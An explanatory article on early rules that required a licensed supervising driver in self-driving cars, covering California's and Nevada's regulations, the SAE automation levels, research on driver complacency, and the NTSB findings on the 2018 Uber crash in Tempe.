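# Requirements for a Licensed Supervising Driver in Early Self-Driving Cars

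## The supervising driver rule and its terms

A supervising driver is a licensed person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car who must watch the road while the car drives and take over when needed. Many of the first rules for self-driving cars required one. The requirement is appealing because states already license drivers, police and courts already know how to deal with them, and someone in the car can brake if the software fails. Engineers and regulators have argued ever since about whether the driver will brake in time.

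### California's draft of December 2015

On 16 December 2015 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the state's drivers and registers its cars, published draft rules for public use of self-driving cars. At the time, only manufacturers' trained staff could operate them. The draft touches on nearly every part of the subject.

California DMV's *Express Terms* (2015) called the supervising driver the "operator". An operator needed both a driving licence and a state certificate for autonomous vehicles. To get the certificate, a person had to complete behind-the-wheel training with the car's manufacturer, which covered switching the automation on and off, overriding false commands during a cyberattack, and the duty to monitor. The operator had to monitor the car "at all times" and be capable of taking immediate control if the technology failed or another emergency arose.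 The operator was also responsible for every traffic violation, including those committed while the software was driving.

Manufacturers held three-year permits that allowed them to operate the cars themselves or lease them to the public, but not sell them. Korosec (2015), in *Google Is ‘Disappointed’ With California’s New Self-Driving Cars Rules*, noted that the DMV did not explain the ban on sales. A likely reason is that the public could use the cars only while the permit was valid, and a manufacturer can take back a leased car more easily than a sold one. Manufacturers also had to report every month on hours and miles in autonomous mode, crashes, cyberattacks and safety-related disengagements, in which the automation met something it could not handle or the operator switched it off because of danger.

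Before applying for a permit, the manufacturer also had to submit the car to an independent testing organisation for a demonstration in California. A single critical driving error, such as a dangerous manoeuvre that forced the driver to intervene, stopped the test. After the manufacturer corrected the fault, the testers had to repeat the whole test.

Finally, the draft excluded any vehicle "capable of operation without the presence of an operator inside". This ruled out the small car Google was developing, which had no steering wheel or pedals. Korosec pointed out that a strict reading would also rule out the driverless self-parking features that Tesla and Mercedes-Benz were working on.

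The DMV gave its reasons in its *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015). The operator was a "safeguard" who could take control when necessary. Manufacturers needed more experience testing driverless vehicles on public roads before the public could use them. The monthly reports would give the department data for its next rules. According to Government Technology, Bernard Soriano of the DMV told reporters on the day the draft was released that regulators did not believe fully autonomous cars had been tested enough on public roads.

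The DMV wanted manufacturers to do more driverless testing, but they could not do it in California, at least until the department wrote the further rules it was promising. The exclusion of driverless cars applied to testing as well as public use, and the state's existing test rules already required a driver in the seat.

Google said it was "gravely disappointed". Chris Urmson, who led its self-driving car project, wrote in a blog post that drivers "can't be trusted to dip in and out" of driving when the car encourages them to relax (quoted in Stark, *Google’s Chris Urmson Blogs at California’s DMV*). Google called this the handoff problem. One of its monthly reports cited a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, in which some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. At highway speed, a car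 travels more than a quarter of a mile in that time. Google added that even after taking control, a person who has just looked up may not understand the traffic well enough to make the right decision. Urmson also objected that requiring a licensed driver keeps the status quo for people who cannot drive, for instance because of poor eyesight or epilepsy (quoted in Fortune, 2016).

Seventeen seconds is at the slow end of one study's results and doesn't represent the typical driver. The objection is still serious because it concerns whether the safeguard works. But it doesn't answer the DMV's other reason, which is that the software may not be ready to operate without a backup. If ordinary drivers are poor backups and the software still needs one, the sensible course is to leave the cars with trained test staff for longer, which is not what Google was asking for.

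Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group in Los Angeles, had been pressing the DMV to resist the carmakers and was pleased with the result. In *California Opens Road To Public Use Of Autonomous Cars*, a news report the group reposted, its spokesman on the subject, John Simpson, said that a so-called self-driving car needs "a steering wheel and pedals and licensed driver" able to take over if something goes wrong. The established carmakers said little. Pritchard (2015), in *Eye on safety, California sets rules for self-driving cars*, suggested that this was because they were adding automation feature by feature, so a rule that kept the driver hindered them less than it hindered Google.

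Some California politicians were less happy with the draft. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Self-Driving Cars* quotes Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor, warning that it "may prove too onerous" and drive the industry to other states. Alex Padilla, who as a state senator had written the law under which the DMV was acting, called for fully autonomous vehicles "sooner rather than later" in the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Padilla Issues Statement on Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2015).

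Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, raised practical objections to the draft rules in Robohub's *California’s new DMV regulations may kill the state’s robocar lead* (2015). He argued that if every operator needs a certificate, nobody can casually rent or borrow such a car. If the operator is also liable for the software's violations, a manufacturer can offer to pay the fine but cannot take the points on the licence. Templeton also predicted that the ban on driverless cars would be very hard to lift, because no official would want to be blamed if somebody later got hurt, but this prediction proved wrong. He was working on delivery robots that the draft would have kept off the roads, so he had an interest in the matter, but his points about certificates and licences stand regardless.

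### How California came to admit driverless cars

The DMV changed course within ten months. On 30 September 2016 it released a revised draft, summarised in its *Invitation to Pre-Notice Public Discussions on Proposed Regulations* (2016). The new draft required a licensed driver only in cars whose automation might hand the driving back to a person. To test driverless cars, a manufacturer would first need a permit, which required trained remote operators, a two-way communication link to the car, and an ordinance or resolution from the local authorities saying where and in what conditions the cars could run. Before letting the public use the cars, it would also need to have filed at least one annual report of unplanned disengagements, which Government Technology read as at least a year of testing. The draft would let manufacturers gain in California the experience that the DMV had asked for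 in 2015.

At a workshop that October, a coalition including Google, Ford, Lyft, Uber and Volvo still objected that the state's approach "could greatly delay" the benefits of the technology, Fortune (2016) reported. Brian Soublet, the DMV's deputy director, responded by asking for concrete suggestions.

Formal proposals followed in March 2017, and the California DMV explained them in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017). The department had considered prohibiting driverless testing but decided against it, citing the rapid advance of the technology and the wish to start testing vehicles that could give people mobility. Neither reason concerned the technology's safety record. The industry had visibly grown, from eleven manufacturers holding test permits in December 2015 to 23 testing by the time of the proposals.

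The DMV dropped several parts of the 2015 scheme. It removed the independent demonstration test because it could not formulate pass/fail criteria that every tester would apply alike, and instead had manufacturers certify that they had tested enough. It also removed the three-year limit on permits and replaced the requirement for a local ordinance with notice to local authorities and coordination with them. A manufacturer that wanted to test driverless cars had to certify that it would assume liability for any collision in which its car was at fault. The scheme still required a licensed human, but as a remote operator, who needed the proper class of licence for the vehicle and the manufacturer's training.

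The final rules allowed driverless operation on public roads, with nobody in the driver's seat, from April 2018. TechRadar's *Self-driving cars in California no longer require a human behind the wheel* described the remote monitor as a person who could take control immediately. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) defines a remote operator more loosely, as someone who "may" have the ability to drive the vehicle or bring it to a safe stop. Test cars could carry members of the public only if nobody paid for the ride. Cars without a steering wheel had to meet federal standards or hold an exemption. In 2026, California reorganized its permits into stages.

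### Nevada, SB 1298 and the testing rules of 2014

Nevada was the first state to authorise self-driving cars, with Assembly Bill 511 of 2011, according to Stinnesbeck, a researcher for the Nevada legislature. The law created a driving licence endorsement and required the state to recognise in it that a person "is not required to actively drive" such a car, as quoted in Justia's *NRS 482A.200* (2014). Nevada's history therefore does not fit a pattern of strict early rules that loosened with time.

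Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), in force from 1 March 2012, set out the detailed terms. The endorsement cost $5. The operator was whoever engaged the automation, and the law treated that person as the driver even if he or she was not in the car. The operator could stay out of the car if its certificate of compliance stated that it could run without the operator inside. The rules for testing were much stricter. A test car had to carry two licensed and trained people, both actively monitoring, with one seated where he or she could take complete control of steering, throttle and brakes. To get a test licence, a company also had to show at least 10,000 miles of earlier driving in autonomous mode. The legislature rewrote the section on endorsements in 2017. Under the current text, in Counsel Stack's *Nev. Rev. Stat. § 482A.200* (2026), no traffic law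 of the state requires a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle while its automated system is driving.

California's Senate Bill 1298 of 2012 required the DMV to write rules for autonomous vehicles "with or without the presence of a driver". Google hosted the signing ceremony. *Automated Vehicles Update* (2015), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, pointed out, however, that the legislature also required the DMV to hold a special public hearing before it could consider letting cars run without a licensed driver inside. CEI strongly disliked the 2015 draft rules but mostly blamed the legislature for them.

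The DMV's first rules, which took effect in September 2014, covered testing. They required a supervising driver, employed or appointed by the developer, whom California calls a test driver and others call a safety driver. Test drivers had to sit in the driver's seat whether or not the automation was on, hold the right class of licence, and be capable of taking over at any time. Autoblog (2014) reported that they also had to take a defensive driving course and that the manufacturer had to carry $5 million of insurance. The 2015 draft extended most of these terms to private customers.

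In these laws, the word "driver" covers three jobs: watching the road, taking over when something goes wrong, and answering to the police. Nevada was willing to hold someone answerable who was not watching the road. California's 2015 draft assigned all three jobs to one person in the driver's seat.

### The SAE levels on one motorway trip

Engineers divide these jobs using a scale from SAE International, a vehicle industry standards body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. The scale runs from Level 0, no sustained automation, to Level 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for supervision, and a single trip shows how they differ. Suppose a woman joins a motorway and switches on the automation. Ten minutes later, a lorry ahead brakes hard. Further on, roadworks send traffic across the centre line between rows of cones, a layout her car's system cannot handle. She then takes her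 exit and drives into town.

At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its speed and distance, but the driver must watch the road and act as the fallback throughout the trip. If a lorry ahead brakes, the car will probably brake too. If it doesn't, the driver must, and she may get no warning that the system is about to fail. At traffic cones, she must notice that the system cannot handle the situation and override it. To override is to take control from the automation, normally by steering or braking, using the manual controls (the steering wheel, brake pedal and accelerator). The driver may stop watching if the system works well for long stretches. In its 2016 draft, the California DMV shared federal concern about such complacency and proposed barring sellers of these systems from using terms like "self-driving" and "auto-pilot", which it would treat as claims of full autonomy.

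At Level 3 the car monitors the road once the driver has switched the system on, so she may look away. The car has to detect the lorry and brake for it, and she need not know that it was there. The cones at the roadworks lie outside the car's operating limits, which are the roads, speeds, weather and times for which its makers designed the system. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain". As the car nears the roadworks, it issues a takeover request, a signal that she must resume driving, which United Nations rules call a "transition demand". She is still the fallback, but she may have been reading just before the request.

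If the supervising driver does not respond, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for a vehicle whose trip should not continue. The 2015 draft did not use this term, but it required manufacturers to describe how the car would come to a safe stop if the technology failed and the operator did not take control, with hazard lights on, as far from the traffic lanes as possible, and with an alert to the emergency services. Where the car stops matters a great deal, because a car that is stable but standing in a live lane is still in danger, even with its hazard lights on.

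At Level 4, the car monitors the road, drives and provides its own fallback, as long as it stays within its operating limits. Nobody needs to be in the driver's seat, and an occupant can sleep even while the car responds to a hazard such as a lorry. The car may prompt the occupant to drive before roadworks, but if they don't wake, it leaves the road or pulls over by itself. If the designers limited the system to motorways, someone with a licence must drive into town or the trip ends at the slip road. Only Level 5 removes that condition, because the car can drive wherever and whenever a human could.

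California's 2015 draft defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person", a definition the DMV later matched to Levels 3 to 5. But the draft also required the operator to monitor the car at all times. It therefore proposed the duties of a Level 2 driver for cars that, by definition, did not need monitoring. Level 2 cars, which do need constant monitoring, counted as driver assistance and fell outside the draft, so their drivers needed no certificate or training.

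The DMV's position has some merit, because the claim that a car needs no watching comes from its manufacturer, and a cautious regulator may want a person to watch until somebody has shown the claim to be true. But the rule has a considerable drawback, because it requires people to keep up a task that the car's design encourages them to drop. The 2016 draft removed this mismatch by requiring a licensed driver only at Level 3.

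### The decisions a rule-maker faces

Regulators must first decide whether a supervising driver makes a self-driving car safer. California's DMV assumed in 2015 that one does, and Google disagreed. If regulators decide that one does, they must specify who may supervise, what that person must do, what means of override the car needs, and how much time the person has to use it. California's draft required "immediate" control but did not give a number of seconds.

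The draft required operators to watch the road but did not require a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to judge whether a driver is attentive and to warn the driver or act if not. It also set no penalty for looking away. Operators were responsible for traffic violations that occurred, so that clause did not penalize an operator who slept through a trip without a violation.

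A rule-maker also has to decide how supervision ends, including what safety record justifies reducing it. The DMV's draft called for three years of monthly reports but gave no figure that would change the supervision requirement. Supervision can also be reduced in stages, for example by road or by speed, and someone has to choose the order. The steering wheel and pedals are removed last, because without them nobody in the car can take over by hand.

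## Whether a supervising driver makes the car safer

The argument for a supervising driver is that people and software make different mistakes. Early driving software fails in ways its designers did not foresee, for example by not recognising an object and driving on as though the road were clear. People rarely make that mistake, so a person watching the road can catch it. Software, in turn, doesn't get tired or look at a phone, as people do. If the two fail on different occasions, the pair should crash less often than either would alone.

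All this assumes that the person keeps watching once the car has taken over the driving.

### Errors and misses

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that assumption:

*crash rate = rate of dangerous errors × share of those errors that the driver misses*

A dangerous error is one that ends in a crash unless somebody intervenes. A driver misses an error if he or she doesn't intervene in time, even after noticing it.

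In a hypothetical example, an early system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles. Its driver has learned to distrust it and misses only 1% of the errors, so the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. The developer then improves the software until it makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. The driver now goes for weeks with nothing to do and misses 20% of the errors, so the car crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

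The figures are made up, but the reasoning holds more generally. If the software makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, the car is safer only if the share the driver misses rises less than tenfold. In the example, the driver of the better car would have to miss fewer than 10% of the errors. Once the software makes fewer than one dangerous error per 100,000 miles, the car is safer than its first version even if the driver misses every error. The problem is the long period before then, when the software is good enough that the driver relaxes but still needs the driver to catch its errors.

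With the same software, even an inattentive driver makes the second car safer, so the example doesn't justify removing the driver. Without one, the car would crash once every 10,000 miles, five times as often as it does with an inattentive driver. But the example does show that a supervised car may not get safer as its software improves.

The formula overstates the benefit of supervision in two ways. First, a driver who intervenes can cause a crash. In one incident during Uber's testing, a safety driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. Second, even a perfectly attentive driver cannot catch some errors. Phil Koopman, an engineer specialising in automated vehicle safety, gives sudden swerves and violent acceleration as examples. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, he argues that regulators and manufacturers should treat such behaviour as a design defect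 instead of blaming the driver.

### Why people stop watching

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people become worse at noticing infrequent signals after watching for a while. Norman Mackworth studied the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force, whose radar operators had to watch a screen for hours for a faint and infrequent signal. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move round a plain dial in equal steps, one per second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. The double steps came every two or three minutes on average, whereas the driver of a good automated car may go weeks without needing to intervene.

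Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that people are poorly suited to supervising automation. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch for the automation's failures, which people do badly. Automation also deprives the operator of practice, so when it fails, someone whose skills have faded has to take over, often in conditions harder than normal operation.

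Later researchers called the resulting lapse "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed their work in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Researchers had found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB itself had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed, and they were less complacent when the task was simple.

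The finding about rare failures matters most here because it connects the two terms in the formula. As the car's error rate falls, the share of errors the driver misses tends to rise. Koopman illustrates this with a hypothetical car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, its driver will be ready to brake at every sign or will switch the feature off. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, it is hard to believe any driver will be ready to brake at the thousandth.

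This research is good evidence for the direction of the effect but much weaker evidence for its size in cars. A missed signal could kill a driver, which gives drivers a reason to watch that Mackworth's volunteers lacked. Estimating the size of the effect in cars requires studies of people using automation on real roads.

### What drivers do over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, ran several such studies with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers lent people cars with Level 2 systems for about a month and filmed them driving.

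*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 drivers in the Boston area, who each drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the drivers took part in three successive groups. The table gives the percentage of driving time that each group spent on other activities that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. It covers only driving above 25 mph on motorway-type roads.

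| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

In the first two weeks, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand. In the next two weeks, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time throughout.

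The rise in groups A and B is based on very little driving, so a rule-maker should be cautious about relying on it. In the second fortnight, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour on the roads that counted, and the ten in group B for about 36 minutes. The estimates are therefore imprecise. For group B, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 4.4 between the two fortnights, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.8. For group A the factor was 3.3, with an interval from 0.96 to 11.2, which includes no change. Almost all of group B's distraction in the second fortnight consisted of activities like eating and grooming, while its use of phones and in-car controls with Pilot Assist fell.

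Group C supplied most of the evidence, with about 26 of the 31 hours of Pilot Assist driving. In the first two weeks, its drivers' odds of being distracted were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as during manual driving (interval 1.1 to 4.6). In the second two weeks, the ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the drivers had also become more distracted during manual driving.

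Group C's results may have been so different for three reasons. Its cars had newer software, whose steering cut out less often. Its drivers used the automation more. The researchers had also told them about the system's benefits, while groups A and B heard mostly about its limits. The study can't separate these explanations, but each fits the view that people watch less when they trust the system more.

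In an earlier analysis of group A, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, Ian Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. The 2024 study includes the same ten people, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied a different system, Tesla's Autopilot. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Model 3 for a month and covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The car prompted them whenever it failed to sense their hands moving the steering wheel, and the prompts grew more insistent if the driver did not respond. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage prompts became 26% more frequent per mile, while prompts that escalated became 64%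 less frequent. The drivers also spent more time on other activities and looking away from the road. Mueller and colleagues think the drivers had learned how long the system would go without prompting them and used that time for something else.

Drivers differed greatly. The system locked out four of the 14 drivers for the rest of a trip after they ignored its prompts, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. A licensing rule also covers people who hardly watch at all, and an average rate of inattention can hide such a person.

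The design of the car also affects how ready people are to intervene. Some systems switch off when the driver tries to steer, while others let the driver share the steering. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to systems that switch off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in awkward situations.

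These studies measured distraction, but the formula uses the share of dangerous errors that drivers miss, which may be different. Drivers who wait for an empty stretch of road to eat could be distracted a quarter of the time but miss fewer than a quarter of the errors. They could also miss a larger share, since a driver whose eyes are on the road may be thinking about something else. The samples are small, the volunteers knew they were being filmed, and a month is short compared with the years people own cars. Still, the studies make it hard to justify a rule that assumes the driver is watching.

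Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles of person and machine. The person drives, and the software, which does not get bored while it waits, steps in only when a collision is near. Reagan and colleagues note that cars with crash-avoidance systems of this kind repeatedly show lower crash rates than cars without them.

### Google's trials with its own employees

Around 2012, Google was planning a system for motorways that it hoped would get a product to market quickly. It learned about the problem in 2013, when it let employees use the cars and filmed them. Dave (2017) reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that the footage showed people napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph.

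John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, described the footage as "pretty scary" and said that the drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness" (CleanTechnica, 2017). In remarks quoted by Trusted Reviews, he said the company ended this part of the project a couple of days after seeing an employee asleep. From then on, it worked only on cars that would not need a person to take over. Krafcik described the same mechanism as in the invented example. The system was so advanced, he said, that drivers "became too comfortable, too quickly" (Business Insider).

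Accounts differ on what the employees had to do. CleanTechnica treats the system as Level 3. Crider (2020) describes a presentation to German carmakers in which Krafcik spoke of hands-free driving with "driver oversight", which sounds more like Level 2. The difference matters less for safety than it might seem, because a sleeping driver can't do what either level requires.

Waymo's public evidence for this episode consists of video clips and anecdotes, and the company did not say how many employees behaved badly or over how many hours. Krafcik also had a commercial interest in the story, because he was presenting Waymo's driverless technology to carmakers as the alternative to driver assistance. On the other hand, Google gave up a product it could have sold years before a driverless car, which suggests that it took the problem seriously. The public did not see the footage until October 2017,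 but it helps explain why Google objected so strongly to California's 2015 draft, since the company had already watched its own employees fail as backup drivers.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 equipped with Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a driver-facing camera.

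| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path. | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, picks her up. The label changes to unknown object, and the software predicts that it will stay still. | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. The software predicts that it will stay still or travel along the next lane. | Looking down |
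| 2.6 to 2.5 | The label changes to bicycle, at first still, then travelling along the next lane. | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The label returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer round it. | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The label returns to bicycle, now fully in the car's path. It is too late to steer round it. The software holds back from braking for one second. | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
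| 0.2 | A warning sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown. | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The car is travelling at 39 mph. | Takes the steering wheel |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software therefore detected Herzberg in plenty of time but failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never tracked her steady movement across the road. Its design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. This was a serious gap in a city, and Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its safety drivers to expect them.

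Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking by one second because it worried that the software would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the car could still avoid a crash afterwards without exceeding a limit on how hard it could brake, the software would brake. If not, it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually rather than brake fully to reduce the impact, because Uber was relying on the driver to take any further action.

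The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put it 34% of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during her previous lap of the route. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver probably could have prevented the crash. The car was coming out of a curve when the radar first detected Herzberg, so even a careful driver might not have seen her at that moment. But by 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on a straight road about 243 feet from her, with working streetlights and nothing between them. Braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond.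 In the formula's terms, the supervising driver missed an error that a person could have caught.

The driver, whom prosecutors later charged, would have met the licence and training requirements of nearly any rule of the period. She had a valid licence and had completed Uber's training, which lasted at least three weeks. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber gave her a performance award in late 2017. The NTSB ruled out her licence, experience, knowledge of the system and fatigue as causes.

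Misconduct and automation complacency both help explain the driver's distraction. She broke Uber's ban on phones, and she put the phone in place before she left the garage. The NTSB accepted that she had chosen to be distracted, but also called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Few people would watch television at the wheel if they had to take over every few minutes. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and dozens of uneventful laps had given her reason to believe that the next one would be uneventful too.

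#### What Uber removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other sat alongside with a laptop, tracking the car's path and noting anything unusual. After installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver in the Tempe crash had started training for the passenger-seat job and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

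The NTSB considered that the second person, besides taking notes, could spot hazards and reminded the driver to do the job. Without that person, the remaining driver had more to do and occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Uber could have checked on its drivers through the camera pointed at them in every car, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. Because the checks were so infrequent, Uber should have suspected that many more drivers were breaking the rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the video of the Tempe driver before the crash.

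Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one set of commands over the other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its own system on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been somewhat worse.

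The formula treats the driver as an addition to the car's other protections, but these decisions show that Uber used the driver as a reason to do without some of them. This weakens the case for supervision. If engineers count on a person to catch the software's errors, they can tolerate more errors and weaker brakes, and the car is then less safe than before if the person looks away.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent complacency. It attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while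 impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. The state had not required Uber to apply for permission to test or to explain how it would keep its drivers attentive.

### Trained safety drivers and owners

Defenders of supervision can answer that the Tempe crash shows what happens when a company neglects its safety drivers, and that a well-run programme would supervise the car better than private owners could. Private owners have nobody overseeing them, but an employer can select and train its drivers, limit their hours, watch them through a camera, dismiss them and put a second person in the car.

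Uber adopted much of this when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car again. A camera monitored the driver, and if the driver looked away for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend at most four hours per shift at the wheel and had to take a break after two. Uber also restricted the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB said that the second person and the live monitoring began to address the failures of oversight.

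Suppose two people supervise the invented car from earlier, which makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and each independently misses 20% of the errors. Both will miss the same error only 4% of the time, so the car will crash once every 250,000 miles, compared with once every 50,000 with one person. Real pairs will do worse, because each may rely on the other, they may distract each other by talking, and the person in the passenger seat can usually only shout.

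Evidence from testing is suggestive at best. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. For much of that time, Uber had two people in each car. This looks like a decent record for immature software, but the share of errors that drivers missed can't be determined without the mileage and the number of errors they caught. The record also doesn't compare these drivers with owners.

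The IIHS and MIT results offer some evidence that training helps. The Volvo drivers who were told about the system's limits at first watched more carefully than those who were told about its benefits. But the software may have caused the difference, and the careful drivers appeared to become more distracted within a month. If the effect of training fades within weeks, it would be of limited use to someone who keeps a car for ten years.

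The Google drivers were employees and the Tempe driver was a trained professional, yet their lapses resemble those of ordinary owners, which counts against the defenders. The NTSB had cited inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of Level 2 cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. Both Google and Uber had cameras in their cars, but hardly anyone at Uber was watching, and Google used its footage afterwards to see what had gone wrong. If safety drivers outperform owners, the most likely reason is that somebody checks on them while they work.

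The argument for safety drivers is plausible, mainly for programmes that check on their drivers continuously, but it does not apply to the public. Even if California's 2015 draft held private customers to the rules for test drivers, they would have no employer or colleague in the next seat to check on them.

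## Who may supervise and what they must do

Nearly every rule that requires a supervising driver also requires that person to hold a driving licence. Rule-makers can add other conditions, such as special training, a clean driving record, sobriety checks, a fixed seat, or a job with the developer. Each condition reduces the number of people who may supervise, so it should also improve safety.

An ordinary driving test shows that a person can drive by hand, which matters once they take over, but not whether they can watch a car drive itself for two hours. A clean record is some evidence of caution. Requiring the driver to be an employee allows somebody to check on them during the shift, but it excludes private owners.

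### California's test drivers

California has the most detailed rules, though only for testing. On 28 April 2026, the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that its new rules had been approved. The provisions on test drivers had changed only slightly over three rounds of public comment.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* keeps the 2014 requirements on seat, licence class and readiness to take over. Its definition of a test driver now also includes monitoring the surroundings and supervising both the vehicle and its automated driving system. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that this means watching events around the vehicle, the response of the steering and brakes, and how the software reacts to the road. A person who watches only the road may see a pedestrian without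 realising that the software will not respond to her.

The rules define the driver's seat as a sitting or standing position inside the vehicle from which a person can do the whole job of driving. The California DMV included standing because it had come across test vehicles whose drivers stood. The definition excludes a passenger seat that has only a stop button, because nobody can steer from there.

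A test driver must be the manufacturer's employee, contractor or "designee", meaning anyone the manufacturer authorises to operate its vehicles. This appears to let a manufacturer appoint a customer, provided the customer meets every qualification below, holds a personal permit from the DMV, and drives for the purpose of testing.

To qualify, a test driver must have held a valid licence for the three years before the application and have no more than one violation point, the number California typically gives for an offence like speeding. Anyone who was at fault in a crash that injured or killed somebody is ineligible, as is anyone with a conviction or licence suspension for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the previous ten years. The wording does not make clear how far back a crash counts, a mistake other rule-makers could easily avoid.

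These conditions still apply after the driver starts work. The manufacturer must enrol each test driver in a state programme through which the DMV notifies employers of changes to their drivers' records. It must immediately remove any driver who no longer qualifies.

The manufacturer designs the training within a required outline. An experienced test driver must give the new driver behind-the-wheel instruction in what the system can and can't do. The course must include defensive driving, with practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and must match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology. The manufacturer sends the DMV a description of the course and reports any important changes within ten business days.

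The test driver must obey traffic law whether the automation is on or off, unless safety requires otherwise. The driver must also know the system's limitations and be able to drive safely in any conditions the test might reasonably involve.

#### Gaps in the qualifications

The rules on test drivers don't require a minimum number of training hours, a final exam, instruction on automation complacency, or a second person in the car. Qualifications like California's keep out people with a record of drunk or dangerous driving, but they do much less to keep a qualified driver from getting bored and losing attention. The Tempe driver wasn't watching the road, even though she was licensed and trained.

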